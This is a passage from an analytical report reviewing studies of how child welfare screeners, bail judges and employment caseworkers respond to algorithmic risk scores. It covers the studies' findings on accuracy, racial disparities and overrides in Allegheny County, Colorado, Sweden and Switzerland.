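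Junior and temporary screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners, who investigated more families at almost every score even though their referrals had similar scores on average. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience made anyone better at compensating for the fault. The study included only 11 senior screeners, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. Supervisors also told them that experienced staff sometimes got the more complex cases, which may explain part of the higher investigation rate. The study can't show whether the senior screeners' extra investigations were worthwhile.

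The screeners and supervisors who spoke to Rittenhouse and colleagues said they judged a child's safety mainly by the child's age and the caller's allegations. In another study of child welfare decisions, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and certain risk factors.

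That objection is sometimes valid. A father who had an addiction six years ago and has been sober for five poses a different risk from one who relapsed last month, and the screener may know which he is. But the objection can also excuse almost any decision, because every score of this kind relies on history. Allegheny's screeners had little chance to learn when the objection was valid. Before the tool was introduced, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they didn't find out what happened to families after deciding whether to recommend an investigation, except in rare cases such as a child's death. The tool gave them more information about a family's past, but none about the results of their own earlier decisions.

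### Did workers or the tool narrow the racial gap?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the tool or the staff reduced racial disparities. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of one study by some of its researchers, credits the staff. If the tool had made every decision alone, the county would have investigated 68% of Black children and 50% of white children, a gap of 18 percentage points. Workers who could see the score investigated 50% of Black children and 43% of white children, a gap of 7 points. The full paper, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, draws on four years of decisions and on interviews with screeners.

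The developers object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone, so Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison purely theoretical. It is still useful to an agency that wants to know what its staff add. A more serious problem is that the result depends on the cut-off score. The cut-off used for these figures would have led to many more investigations of both groups. A stricter cut-off, matched to the number of investigations the county could carry out, might have made the gap smaller or larger.

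Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving white children but no Black children. The tool's introduction reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among families with scores of 18 to 20, for whom the tool usually recommended an investigation, the gap was 9.2 points before the tool and fell by 6.0 points.

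The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. The gap was about 11 points when workers decided without the tool and about 7 or 8 when they decided with it, and it would have been 18 if the tool had decided alone. The workers therefore narrowed the gap relative to full automation, and the tool narrowed it relative to the workers' unaided judgment. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since GroupLens reports on children and Rittenhouse and colleagues on referrals.

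The combination can have a smaller gap than either part. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of every 100 referred Black families have high scores, compared with 40 of every 100 white families.

| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: every high scorer and nobody else | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Workers without the score: 70% of Black and 50% of white high scorers, 40% of everyone else | 58 | 44 | 14 |
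| Workers with the score: 70% of all high scorers, 35% of everyone else | 56 | 49 | 7 |

When the tool decides alone, the difference in scores carries over fully into a difference in investigations. Workers who don't see the score reduce that difference because they also investigate many low-scoring families, but they treat high-scoring families unequally. When workers see the score, they stop treating high-scoring families unequally and still use their own judgment for other families.

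After Allegheny County introduced the tool, the gap between the rates at which Black and white families were investigated narrowed, most of all among families with high risk scores. The gap also became more consistent from one screener to another. Before that, a few screeners had investigated Black families far more often than white ones.

In the example, workers investigate only two fewer Black families but five more white ones. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), an advocacy group, made a similar complaint about the real tool. After an earlier evaluation found that the county had opened more cases on white children, the group complained that the county had reduced the disparity by labelling more white parents as abusers. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly agree about what happened. Their results suggest that the tool disproportionately added white families at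 high risk of a removal.

Whether that was an improvement depends on whether those families needed an investigation. Referrals that staff did not investigate but that involved a child's removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of white referrals and from 3.0% to 2.7% of Black ones. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 21.7% to 17.8% of white referrals and from 24.8% to 20.2% of Black ones. Among high-scoring referrals, however, more investigations ended without a removal, and it is unclear how many of those families got useful help instead. These are simple comparisons over time, and removal is a decision that officials can get wrong.

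There are other reasons to be cautious about crediting the tool. The overall gap widened again in later years, and the improvement lasted only among high scorers. Fogliato and colleagues, who used a shorter period ending in 2017, found no significant change in racial disparities. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also disclose that they built the tool under contract with the county and have interests in a data consultancy. This doesn't make their figures wrong, but it would be better to have an independent team repeat the analysis. The randomised trial that Grimon and Mills ran in Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* (2025), matters because a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate a tool's effects from those of everything else that changed.

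Cheng and Chouldechova found that after the tool's introduction, workers still investigated Black children more often than white children at almost every displayed score. But the difference disappeared once they accounted for the software error and the details of the referral. The displayed score was more often too high for white families, so a Black family and a white family with the same displayed score didn't always have the same correct score. Some of the effect of this software error would have looked like staff bias in a simple audit of override rates by race.

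### The tool today

The county has updated the software several times. The third version, in use since July 2019, was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues finished their paper in 2026. The fault lasted until February 2019. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for disclosing it, because such errors are common but not often disclosed.

AP's *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* reported that the Justice Department was examining the tool after concerns about possible discrimination against families with disabilities. In July 2026, *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) described the inquiry as still open and without public findings. That article names no individual authors and comes from a campaign against such tools, so it is weak evidence of where the inquiry stands.

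## Child protection in Colorado: a randomised trial of giving workers a score

In one of Colorado's largest counties, Grimon and Mills let workers see a score similar to Allegheny County's for some families, chosen at random, and not for others. Allegheny had introduced its score for all its hotline staff at once, so researchers there had to compare decisions before and after. In the Colorado trial, workers investigated about as many families with the score as without it, and they didn't follow it closely. But children whose scores workers could see went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with abuse and neglect. Studies in two other counties with very similar tools found only modest effects on decisions.

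None of these tools makes a recommendation, so the evidence here concerns reactions to a score, not overrides.

### What the teams saw

Three or four teams met each weekday morning to review new referrals. Each team had about five members, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers. After someone read out the caller's account, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The team then discussed the family until everyone agreed on whether to investigate. Teams decided to investigate about 30% of referrals.

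The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove the child to foster care within two years. The chance of removal was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The software relied mostly on records of the family's earlier contact with child protection, and workers could look up nearly all of these themselves. It didn't use the new allegation.

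Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but left them free to ignore it. Training included examples in which following the score would have been wrong. If a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation even when the family has no history and a low score. A family with a long history may score very high, but the agency can't investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

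The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. The trial randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to teams or hidden, and a household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. Teams recorded the score in 73% of the cases in which it was available, and may have looked at it in others without recording it. Grimon and Mills excluded about a third of the children originally randomised, mostly because a sibling was already in the trial or because the referral had not gone to an ordinary team. Among the remaining children, the two groups were similar at the start.

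### Fewer hospital visits

Hospital records from the whole state supplied the outcomes, so the trial didn't have to judge the agency's decisions by its own later decisions. From 30 days after each child's first referral, Grimon and Mills counted six types of visit: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries, and visits that a doctor had coded as maltreatment. They combined these into a harm index:

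h_i = (1/6)·Σ_k (y_ik − m_k)/s_k

Here, y_ik is child i's number of visits of type k, and m_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of that number in the control group (children without visible scores). They then rescaled the index so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Outcome | Control group | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
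| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent visits per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Drug or alcohol visits per child | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

The 21% reduction in injuries amounts to about three fewer visits per 100 children. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 43% to an increase of about 2%. All six types of visit became less common, but none of the reductions is significant at the 5% level on its own.

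The combined index does reach that level, but barely. Grimon and Mills registered the six components in advance, but not this way of combining them. The index gives rare types of visit as much weight as common ones. A simple count of separate visits fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.100.

A few children also have a large influence on the average index. The worst 1% is only about 47 children across both groups, and the highest index among them was 29. In a group of about 2,300, one child with that index raises the average by more than 0.012, a quarter of the estimated effect. A test that repeatedly reshuffled the groups still gave a p-value of 0.04, so the index result doesn't depend on the usual statistical formula. But it could have been quite different if a few families had been assigned to the other group.

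One check supports the idea that seeing the score made the difference. For 11% of the children assigned to have a visible score, the team tried to look up the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children suffered about as much harm as children in the control group.

### Results by group

In the control group, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered more harm than other children. The estimates suggest the score narrowed these gaps by 50% to 80%, but they are too imprecise to rule out no change. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which came from an error in how a statistical command handled the variables. The February 2026 version corrects the error.

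Among children with below-median scores, teams in the control group were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams that could see the score investigated the two groups at similar rates.

However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and once Grimon and Mills had divided them by score and by whether the team could see it, the smallest groups had little more than 20. In a group that small, one family with three children can shift the investigation rate by 13 points, the same as the estimated fall for Black children overall. Low-scoring Black children did not appear to come to more harm when teams investigated fewer of them, but the trial was probably too small to detect anything short of a very large increase.

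### How the same number of investigations could do more good

Teams with the score didn't shift their investigations towards high scorers. In both groups, the chance of an investigation was about the same at every score. One reason may be that the agency already knew many of the high scorers. It had investigated 30% of the children with the top score within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

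Teams could still have made better choices among families with the same score. Suppose 100 children have the same score and a team can visit 30 of them. Without visits, 20 of the 100 will be injured, and visiting one of those 20 prevents the injury half the time. A team that chooses at random will visit 6 of the 20 on average and prevent 3 injuries. A team that visits 10 of the 20 will prevent 5. Both teams make 30 visits, but 14 of the children the first team doesn't visit are injured, compared with 10 for the second.

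In the trial, among children whom teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 lower when the score had been available, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. Investigators didn't routinely see the scores, so they had no obvious reason to search some children more carefully.

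Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history, so teams could concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed at home instead of piecing together years of records. Teams' notes give this some support. When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to contain words related to time. But the time words included "prior" and "past" as well as "new" and "current", so teams may instead have talked more about history.

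Nearly all the estimated benefit came from complicated referrals, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss or whose notes expressed uncertainty. A summary should help most in such cases, but these children also had more harm to prevent, which could produce the same pattern. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

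If their explanation is right, how often a team goes against the score is a poor measure of how well the team uses it. A team might see a score of 19, look at what has changed since the last investigation, and correctly decide that another investigation would achieve nothing.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. To estimate what would have happened in such a group, Grimon and Mills ranked the control group by score and assumed that the top 30% would be investigated, the same share that the teams investigated.

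Where the algorithm and the team would have made the same decision, the child's actual outcome is the answer. Where they would have disagreed, the outcome is missing because of selective labels, so Grimon and Mills filled the gap with two assumptions:

- If the team investigated and the algorithm wouldn't have, the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- If the algorithm would have investigated and the team didn't, an investigation would have reduced the child's harm by a fixed amount R, but never below the level of a child with no hospital visits. They tried a range of values for R.

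Here is an invented example that counts hospital visits, with R equal to one visit:

| Child | Team's decision | Algorithm's decision | Actual visits | Estimated visits under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investigate | Investigate | 2 | 2 |
| B | Investigate | Leave alone | 1 | 1 |
| C | Leave alone | Investigate | 3 | 2 |
| D | Leave alone | Leave alone | 0 | 0 |

The total falls from 6 to 5, which makes the algorithm appear to do better. But if the team's investigation of B prevented two hospital visits, B would have had 3 visits without it, and the algorithm's total would have been 7.

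The assumption about children like B was chosen to favour the algorithm, since it guarantees that the algorithm does no worse than the unaided teams. Even so, average harm was lower with teams that had the score than with the algorithm for any R below 1 standard deviation, and about the same for larger values. An R of 1 would be implausibly large, since children in foster care differed from other children by only about 0.5 standard deviations.

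The difference between the assisted teams and the algorithm's best case isn't statistically significant. So the claim in the paper's abstract that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is too strong when applied to harm. The algorithm would probably have done worse than its best case, but the trial can't show how much worse.

Fairness in who gets investigated is easier to compare because the scores determine whom the algorithm would choose, so the comparison doesn't require estimating outcomes. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams did. For every group the paper examined, the estimated gaps were smaller for the assisted teams than for the algorithm alone, though some estimates are imprecise.

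Agencies are more likely to consider a rule that requires an investigation above some high score, as Allegheny County's mandatory flag did. In the control group, children who scored 20 but whom teams didn't investigate had a harm index almost 0.6 above average, so such a rule might have protected many of them. When teams could see the score, the index for these children was only 0.1 above average. If this difference (p = 0.070) is real, teams that consulted the score were already investigating most of the top scorers who were in danger, and a rule would have added many investigations for little benefit.

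### Scores in the morning but not the afternoon

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that adopted a tool of the same design in December 2021. (Vaithianathan also led development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial.) For technical reasons, teams that met in the morning could see the score but those that met in the afternoon could not.

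Haim and Vaithianathan describe the effects as modest. In their fullest analysis, teams that used the score were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate low- and medium-risk families, with no clear change for higher-risk ones. An analysis in the appendix instead compares referrals by whether the score was available, which avoids the problem that teams chose when to use it. In that analysis, the estimated effect was a drop in the investigation rate of about 4 points for low-risk families and an increase of about 5 points for high-risk ones.

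The colour on the screen may itself have influenced decisions. Families just above the cut-off where the display turned from orange to red were more likely to be investigated than those just below it, although their underlying risk was almost the same. Most of the other colour changes made no difference.

This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial. The database holds about 130,000 records, each for one child in one referral, but the main analysis uses only 6,845 of them and the appendix about 22,800. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. To separate the tool's effect from a longstanding difference between the sessions, researchers need each session's investigation rate from before the tool was introduced. The paper's methods section describes such a comparison, but according to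 its discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made it impossible.

Haim and Vaithianathan also say that the effects faded even as teams used the score more often, but they don't report how large the decline was. They suggest that workers had either learned from the score or learned to disregard it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the last quarter of children to enter showed no benefit. But those children had less time in which to need hospital care, so this isn't good evidence that the effects faded.

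Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could make the score harder to ignore by investigating every high-risk family unless the team overrides that default and gives a reason. In their data, the score predicted removals better than teams' decisions did. But teams are deciding whether an investigation is justified and would help, not predicting removals, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal or prevent one. Grimon and Mills's results for children who scored 20 suggest that such a default might achieve little where teams already take the score into account.

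### What teams said in Douglas County

Douglas County, Colorado, ran its own randomised trial of a similar tool. The transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues analysed come from this trial and cover 207 referrals in 41 team meetings, soon after the tool's introduction. Only some teams had access to scores, and they looked at the score after discussing the referral and reaching an initial view.

A high score changed only two decisions, moving both towards a response. In one case, a team had decided not to investigate a vague report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a member pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

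Otherwise, teams that disagreed with a score usually found reasons to discount it, some of them sound. One team took no action on a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns that seemed to explain the score. In four other cases, the family was already in touch with social workers or the parents had a referral to a counsellor.

Workers' other explanations for scores were guesses. One worker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records at all. Teams also never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. People who look for flaws only in scores they disagree with will keep finding reasons to stand by their first judgment, even when it is wrong.

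The transcripts can't show whether the unchanged decisions were right. Eiermann and colleagues found no association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72) and took this to confirm that the scores rarely made teams reconsider. On its own, the lack of association is weak evidence for that, because Grimon and Mills found a similarly flat relationship in a county where the score seems to have helped.

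Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman analysed the outcomes of the Douglas County trial in a 2025 paper. According to a summary by Eiermann and colleagues, workers with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no more likely to investigate low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills, who cite a 2022 version of the paper, mention slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. They add that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children's later outcomes, because of the pandemic and the way the trial assigned scores.

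Douglas County randomised access to the score by team each day rather than by family, so a family whose first referral was handled without a score could have its second handled with one. If half the teams had access, a family referred three times would have an 87.5% chance of having at least one referral handled by a team with the score. That leaves few repeatedly referred families whose cases were always handled without it for comparison.

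### Why the results might differ

| | Grimon and Mills | Haim and Vaithianathan | Douglas County trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had a visible score | Randomly chosen families | Families discussed in the morning | Families seen by randomly chosen teams |
| When the team looked | Before deliberating | During the meeting | After reaching an initial view |
| Evidence of an effect | Hospital visits and decisions | Mainly decisions | Decisions and transcripts |

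The software probably doesn't explain why the score seems to have helped in one of the three counties. All three tools used past records to predict removal within two years, put the result on a scale from 1 to 20 and left out the new allegation. Group discussion alone can't explain it either, because all three counties made decisions in teams. In their own trial, Grimon and Mills found no clear link between a team's size and the reduction in harm.

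The choice of outcome probably matters more. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how many families teams investigated and how closely those decisions followed the score, they too would have reported almost no effect. They found the benefit in hospital records, which the other studies didn't use. In the western county, the score may have helped teams choose better among families with similar scores without anyone noticing. That is less likely in Douglas County, where teams had mostly decided before they saw the score.

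The timing of the score could also explain why the Douglas County teams made so little use of it. Seeing the score before the discussion can prompt workers to ask questions, such as what has changed since the last referral. Once they have stated a view in front of colleagues, they are more likely to respond to the score by defending that view. But if workers see the score early, they may lean towards it even when it is wrong, as they did slightly in Allegheny County. None of these studies randomised the timing, so its effect is unknown.

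Chance may also account for some of the spread. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the harm index runs from about −0.099 to −0.001. If the true effect is close to −0.001, the three counties may hardly differ.

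## Employment services in Sweden and Switzerland: departures that missed the policy's aims

Public employment services can't coach or train everyone who loses a job, so many try to save this help for people who would otherwise be out of work for a long time. In Sweden, software recommended who should get help, and caseworkers could reject the recommendation. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers saw only a prediction of how long each person would take to find a job, so they had no recommendation to override. In both places, caseworkers' choices meant that some of the help went to people other than those the policy was supposed to reach.

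### What the Swedish software recommended

The Swedish evidence comes from *Prediction versus Discretion*, a working paper by Rambjer (2025) that covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. People who register as unemployed answer questions online about their age, education, country of birth and the work they want. The software adds their history with the agency and statistics for their postcode, then scores their chance of finding a job within six months without help.

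If the score is above a cut-off, the software recommends that the person look for work alone. Otherwise it recommends a programme, either job search assistance, in which a private company helps with applications and interviews, or intensive support, such as vocational training or a language course. The cut-off was higher for people who had been out of work for many months. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score.

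The tool wasn't very accurate. The agency calculated that it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It was trained on incomplete records. In a manual check, 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or course that was missing from the agency's registers. The tool also relied so heavily on postcodes that it distinguished poorly between neighbours. A caseworker who had just spoken to the jobseeker should have had plenty of information to add.

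Caseworkers could choose freely between independent search and intensive support. They needed a committee's approval to give someone job search assistance that the software hadn't recommended, and had to record a reason for withholding it when the software had. The following table covers a slightly larger sample than the main analysis:

| Recommendation | Searched alone | Went to a programme |
|---|---|---|
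| Search alone | 107,865 | 10,953 (9%) |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 (40%) | 4,270 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 (74%) | 1,443 |

13.5% of decisions departed from the recommendation on whether to use a programme. The recommendation seems to have made no difference in borderline cases, since people just below the cut-off were about as likely to enter a programme as people just above it.

Some of these departures may not have been overrides. The agency's data did not record the final decision, so Rambjer partly inferred it from whether the person started a programme within three months. If someone accepted a training place but found work before the course began, the case would count as a departure even though the caseworker had followed the recommendation.

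### Why it matters who gets which caseworker

Jobseekers book their first meeting by choosing a free time slot, without knowing which caseworker they will get. The agency distributes the slots among caseworkers in no systematic way, so each caseworker sees roughly the same mix of people. Rambjer checked this and found that jobseekers' characteristics strongly predicted their scores but had almost no relation to how often their caseworkers departed from recommendations.

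These caseworkers also did little besides assess people and assign them to programmes. Private companies did the coaching, and a separate unit checked whether people were looking for work. So if one caseworker's clients found jobs more often than another's, the most likely reasons are chance and the caseworkers' decisions about programmes.

### Estimating the results of strict adherence

To judge the departures, Rambjer needed to know how people would have fared if caseworkers had always followed the software. Because of selective labels, the records can't show whether someone who went to a programme would have found work alone. She used a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed for studying judges. Here it is with invented numbers:

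1. Choose a cut-off for the score. Suppose 85% of all jobseekers score above it. The algorithm would leave this whole group to search alone.

2. For each caseworker, calculate what share of her clients in this group she left to search alone, and how many of those found work. Suppose that among caseworkers who left 80% of the group alone, 62% of those people found work, and that the figure was 60% for caseworkers who left 90% alone.

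3. Draw a straight line through these results and extend it to a caseworker who leaves 100% of the group alone. The line reaches 58%, which is the estimated employment rate under the algorithm.

4. Compare this with caseworkers who left 85% of their entire caseload alone. If 56% of the people they left alone found work, they did 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

5. Repeat this for other cut-offs, so that each caseworker's results can be set against those of an algorithm that leaves the same share of people alone.

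In symbols, the line in step 3 is

M_j = β₀ + β₁(R_j − 1) + e_j

where R_j is the share of the group that caseworker j left alone, M_j is the employment rate among those people, and e_j is the caseworker's distance from the line. When R_j is 1, the middle term disappears, so β₀ is the estimate for the algorithm.

The comparison has to hold fixed the share of people left to search for work alone, because a caseworker who selects fewer people can pick those with the best prospects. In Sweden, following every recommendation would have left 91% of people to search alone, and an estimated 56.6% of them would have found full-time work within six months. Caseworkers left 87.4% to search alone, and 56.5% of them found such work. The caseworkers selected a smaller share of people, so their group should have had a higher employment rate, but the two rates were almost the same.

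The method requires no assumption about whether programmes help, but it depends on the extended line being right. Across whole caseloads, the share that caseworkers left alone ranged from 71% to 97%, so the estimate for 100% lies beyond the data. Rambjer also calculated the best and worst results possible without extending a line, but that range was too wide to be informative. It included both the estimate for the algorithm and the caseworkers' actual average.

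### Nine judges in ten did worse

Angelova and colleagues used the method to study bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and judges could override it. Their study is evidently the source of the finding, mentioned earlier, that a minority of judges beat an algorithm by using relevant private information.

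When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have done while releasing the same share of defendants. On average, their overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Nearly 70% of judges would have had better results if they had chosen their overrides at random.

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. It also gives an example of how overrides can go wrong. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, the less accurate judges, but not the more accurate ones, released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them.

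The more accurate and less accurate judges had spent similar numbers of years on the bench. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

The bail results are easier to interpret than the Swedish ones because the law gives judges only one legitimate aim in bail decisions, preventing misconduct before trial. If misconduct rises while the release rate stays the same, the judges have made worse choices. A Swedish caseworker, by contrast, is supposed to consider both how much someone needs a programme and how much it would help.

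### What the Swedish departures achieved

Among the people Swedish caseworkers left to search alone, employment within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had left the same share alone. Caseworkers had therefore put some people who would have managed alone into programmes, and had left out others with poorer prospects. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm. On average, they still did half a point better than random assignment. (One sentence in the paper says half a point worse, but that contradicts its other figures.)

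Managers had already weakened the software's targeting by raising the cut-off for people who had been unemployed for longer. The original ranking would have beaten random assignment by 2.8 points, but the version with changing cut-offs beat it by only 1.8. The "algorithm" in such comparisons therefore includes policy choices. This one may have been justified, since the government had told the agency to give priority to people who were already long-term unemployed as well as those at risk of it.

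Choosing people with better prospects can be sensible if they gain more from a programme, though this benefit-based allocation conflicts with allocation by need. If the Swedish caseworkers were good at spotting who would gain, those who departed from the recommendations more often should have had more clients in work overall.

Compared with no departures at all, the average rate of departure was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point drop in full-time employment within six months, or roughly one fewer person in full-time work for every ten departures. The estimated drop shrank only slightly when Rambjer left out people who were still in a programme at six months, so having less time to look for work while in a programme probably explains little of it. After 12 months, the estimated drop was about half as large and no longer statistically significant, but earnings over the whole year were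 still about 3% lower.

It is unclear which departures reduced employment. The estimates suggest that employment fell when caseworkers added someone to a programme and rose when they kept someone out, but neither result is statistically significant. A year may also be too short to see the benefits of a long training course. The findings give reason to doubt that caseworkers' choices helped in the short run, but they don't show that the extra programme places were wasted.

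The caseworkers who did better than the algorithm had about the same experience as the others and departed from its recommendations slightly less often (12% against 14%). Overall, 43% of their clients were in work after six months, against 37% of the other caseworkers' clients. Part of that difference is due to the selection method, because Rambjer identified the better caseworkers by the employment of clients who searched for work alone, and those clients make up most of the total.

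### Wrong predictions or other aims?

Rambjer argues that poor predictions of who would find work can't fully explain why caseworkers missed the needs-based target. She examined 502 people for whom the software had recommended job search assistance. Caseworkers left these people to search alone, expecting them to find a job soon. They found work at a rate 6.8 percentage points above the estimated average for all jobseekers, so the caseworkers' predictions were somewhat informative.

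This is limited evidence that the caseworkers had other aims, because they could predict better than chance and still predict worse than the software, which also beats chance. The 502 people had also been unemployed for longer than the average jobseeker. Ruling out poor prediction would require comparing the caseworkers' predictions with the algorithm's for the same people.

The other reasons that caseworkers gave are more revealing:

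| Reason for withholding job search assistance | People | Employment compared with the average for all jobseekers |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Likely to find work soon | 502 | +6.8 points |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Getting help from a transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Declined to take part | 195 | −32.0 points |

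Transition organisations, run by employers and unions, help people who have lost their jobs. The agency's guidelines treated people as ineligible for a programme if they were already getting this help, sat on a company's board, or had a job starting within 90 days. These three reasons account for 1,907 of the 2,604 people in the table, so most of these caseworkers were applying an eligibility rule rather than making a prediction. When a caseworker left a board member to look for work alone, the study's measure usually counted against her, even though she had followed the guidelines. The agency could have avoided many of these overrides by asking about eligibility at registration and building the rules into the software.

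Eligibility doesn't explain the caseworkers' poor results overall, because people with a job lined up did so well that they more than made up for the company directors. Caseworkers also had to give reasons only when they withheld job search assistance. In most departures, they sent someone to a programme after the software had recommended searching alone, and they recorded no reason.

Caseworkers are supposed to listen when jobseekers object to a programme, but they can insist on it, and someone who still refuses risks losing benefits. Only about 24% of those who declined and were excused found work within six months, so by the study's measure excusing them was a bad decision. The study has no data on whether jobseekers thought their caseworkers had treated them fairly, so it can't show whether forcing more of them to take part would have been worth the resentment.

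### Immigrants, natives and what "bias" means

The software recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Caseworkers sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of people born in Sweden. This narrowed the gap from 9.5 to 2.6 percentage points, almost entirely because caseworkers sent more people born in Sweden. Rambjer describes the software as biased against natives and concludes that caseworkers reduced the bias.

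Her measure of bias compares groups, not individuals. Let s_N and s_I be the shares of natives and immigrants who go to programmes, let μ_N and μ_I be the estimated shares who would find work if everyone searched alone, and let μ be that share for all jobseekers. Then

bias = s_N·(μ_N/μ) − s_I·(μ_I/μ)

The measure is zero when s_I/s_N = μ_N/μ_I, where s is the share of immigrants (I) or natives (N) sent to programmes and μ is the share who would find work alone. For example, if 60% of natives and 50% of immigrants would find work alone, immigrants should go to programmes 1.2 times as often as natives. By this standard, the software still sent immigrants to programmes too often, by about 7 percentage points.

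But a perfectly accurate tool could fail the same test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 natives and 15 of every 100 immigrants have only a 10% chance of finding work alone, while everyone else has a 60% chance. A tool that assigned places by need would send those 5 natives and 15 immigrants to a programme, giving immigrants three times as many places per person. The average chance of finding work is 57.5% for natives and 52.5% for immigrants, so under Rambjer's standard immigrants should get only 1.1 times as many. The tool would look biased even though it had followed need, because the two groups' averages differ much less than their shares of people with poor chances.

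The Swedish software wasn't perfectly accurate, and it may well have underestimated natives' need for help, though the group figures alone can't establish that it did. It also isn't obvious that natives lost out by getting fewer programme places, since greater departure from the recommendations was associated with lower employment among them. Rambjer finds no such effect for immigrants and concludes that departures left their employment unchanged, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the one for natives.

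### When caseworkers ignored the tool

Two decades earlier, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2006) had run a randomised pilot in Switzerland in which some caseworkers got a statistical tool to help them choose programmes. According to Rambjer, caseworkers mostly didn't follow its recommendations, and employment didn't differ significantly between jobseekers whose caseworkers had the tool and those whose caseworkers didn't. Such a result is almost no evidence of how good the recommendations were, because even good advice will appear to have no effect if caseworkers ignore it.

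Caseworkers in Fribourg also resisted at first. Arni and Körtner (2026) report in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* that the tool required caseworkers to fill in an extra questionnaire about each jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and approach to job hunting. Many refused until their supervisors made it more or less compulsory. Arni and Körtner therefore analyse only the period from October 2013 to February 2014, after participation had settled at about 90%.

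### More meetings for people with good prospects

The Fribourg experiment included 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers. After the first meeting, the caseworker filled in the questionnaire and estimated how long the person would be out of work. The software then made its own prediction, but showed it for only a random half of each caseworker's clients. Officials hoped caseworkers would notice people at risk of long unemployment and help them early.

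Showing the predictions had no clear effect on programme places, sanctions or the number of applications that caseworkers demanded. But it made a second meeting within a month about 6 percentage points more likely for people predicted to find work within 90 days, the group that was supposed to need the least attention. For people predicted to take longer, a second meeting became slightly less likely, if anything.

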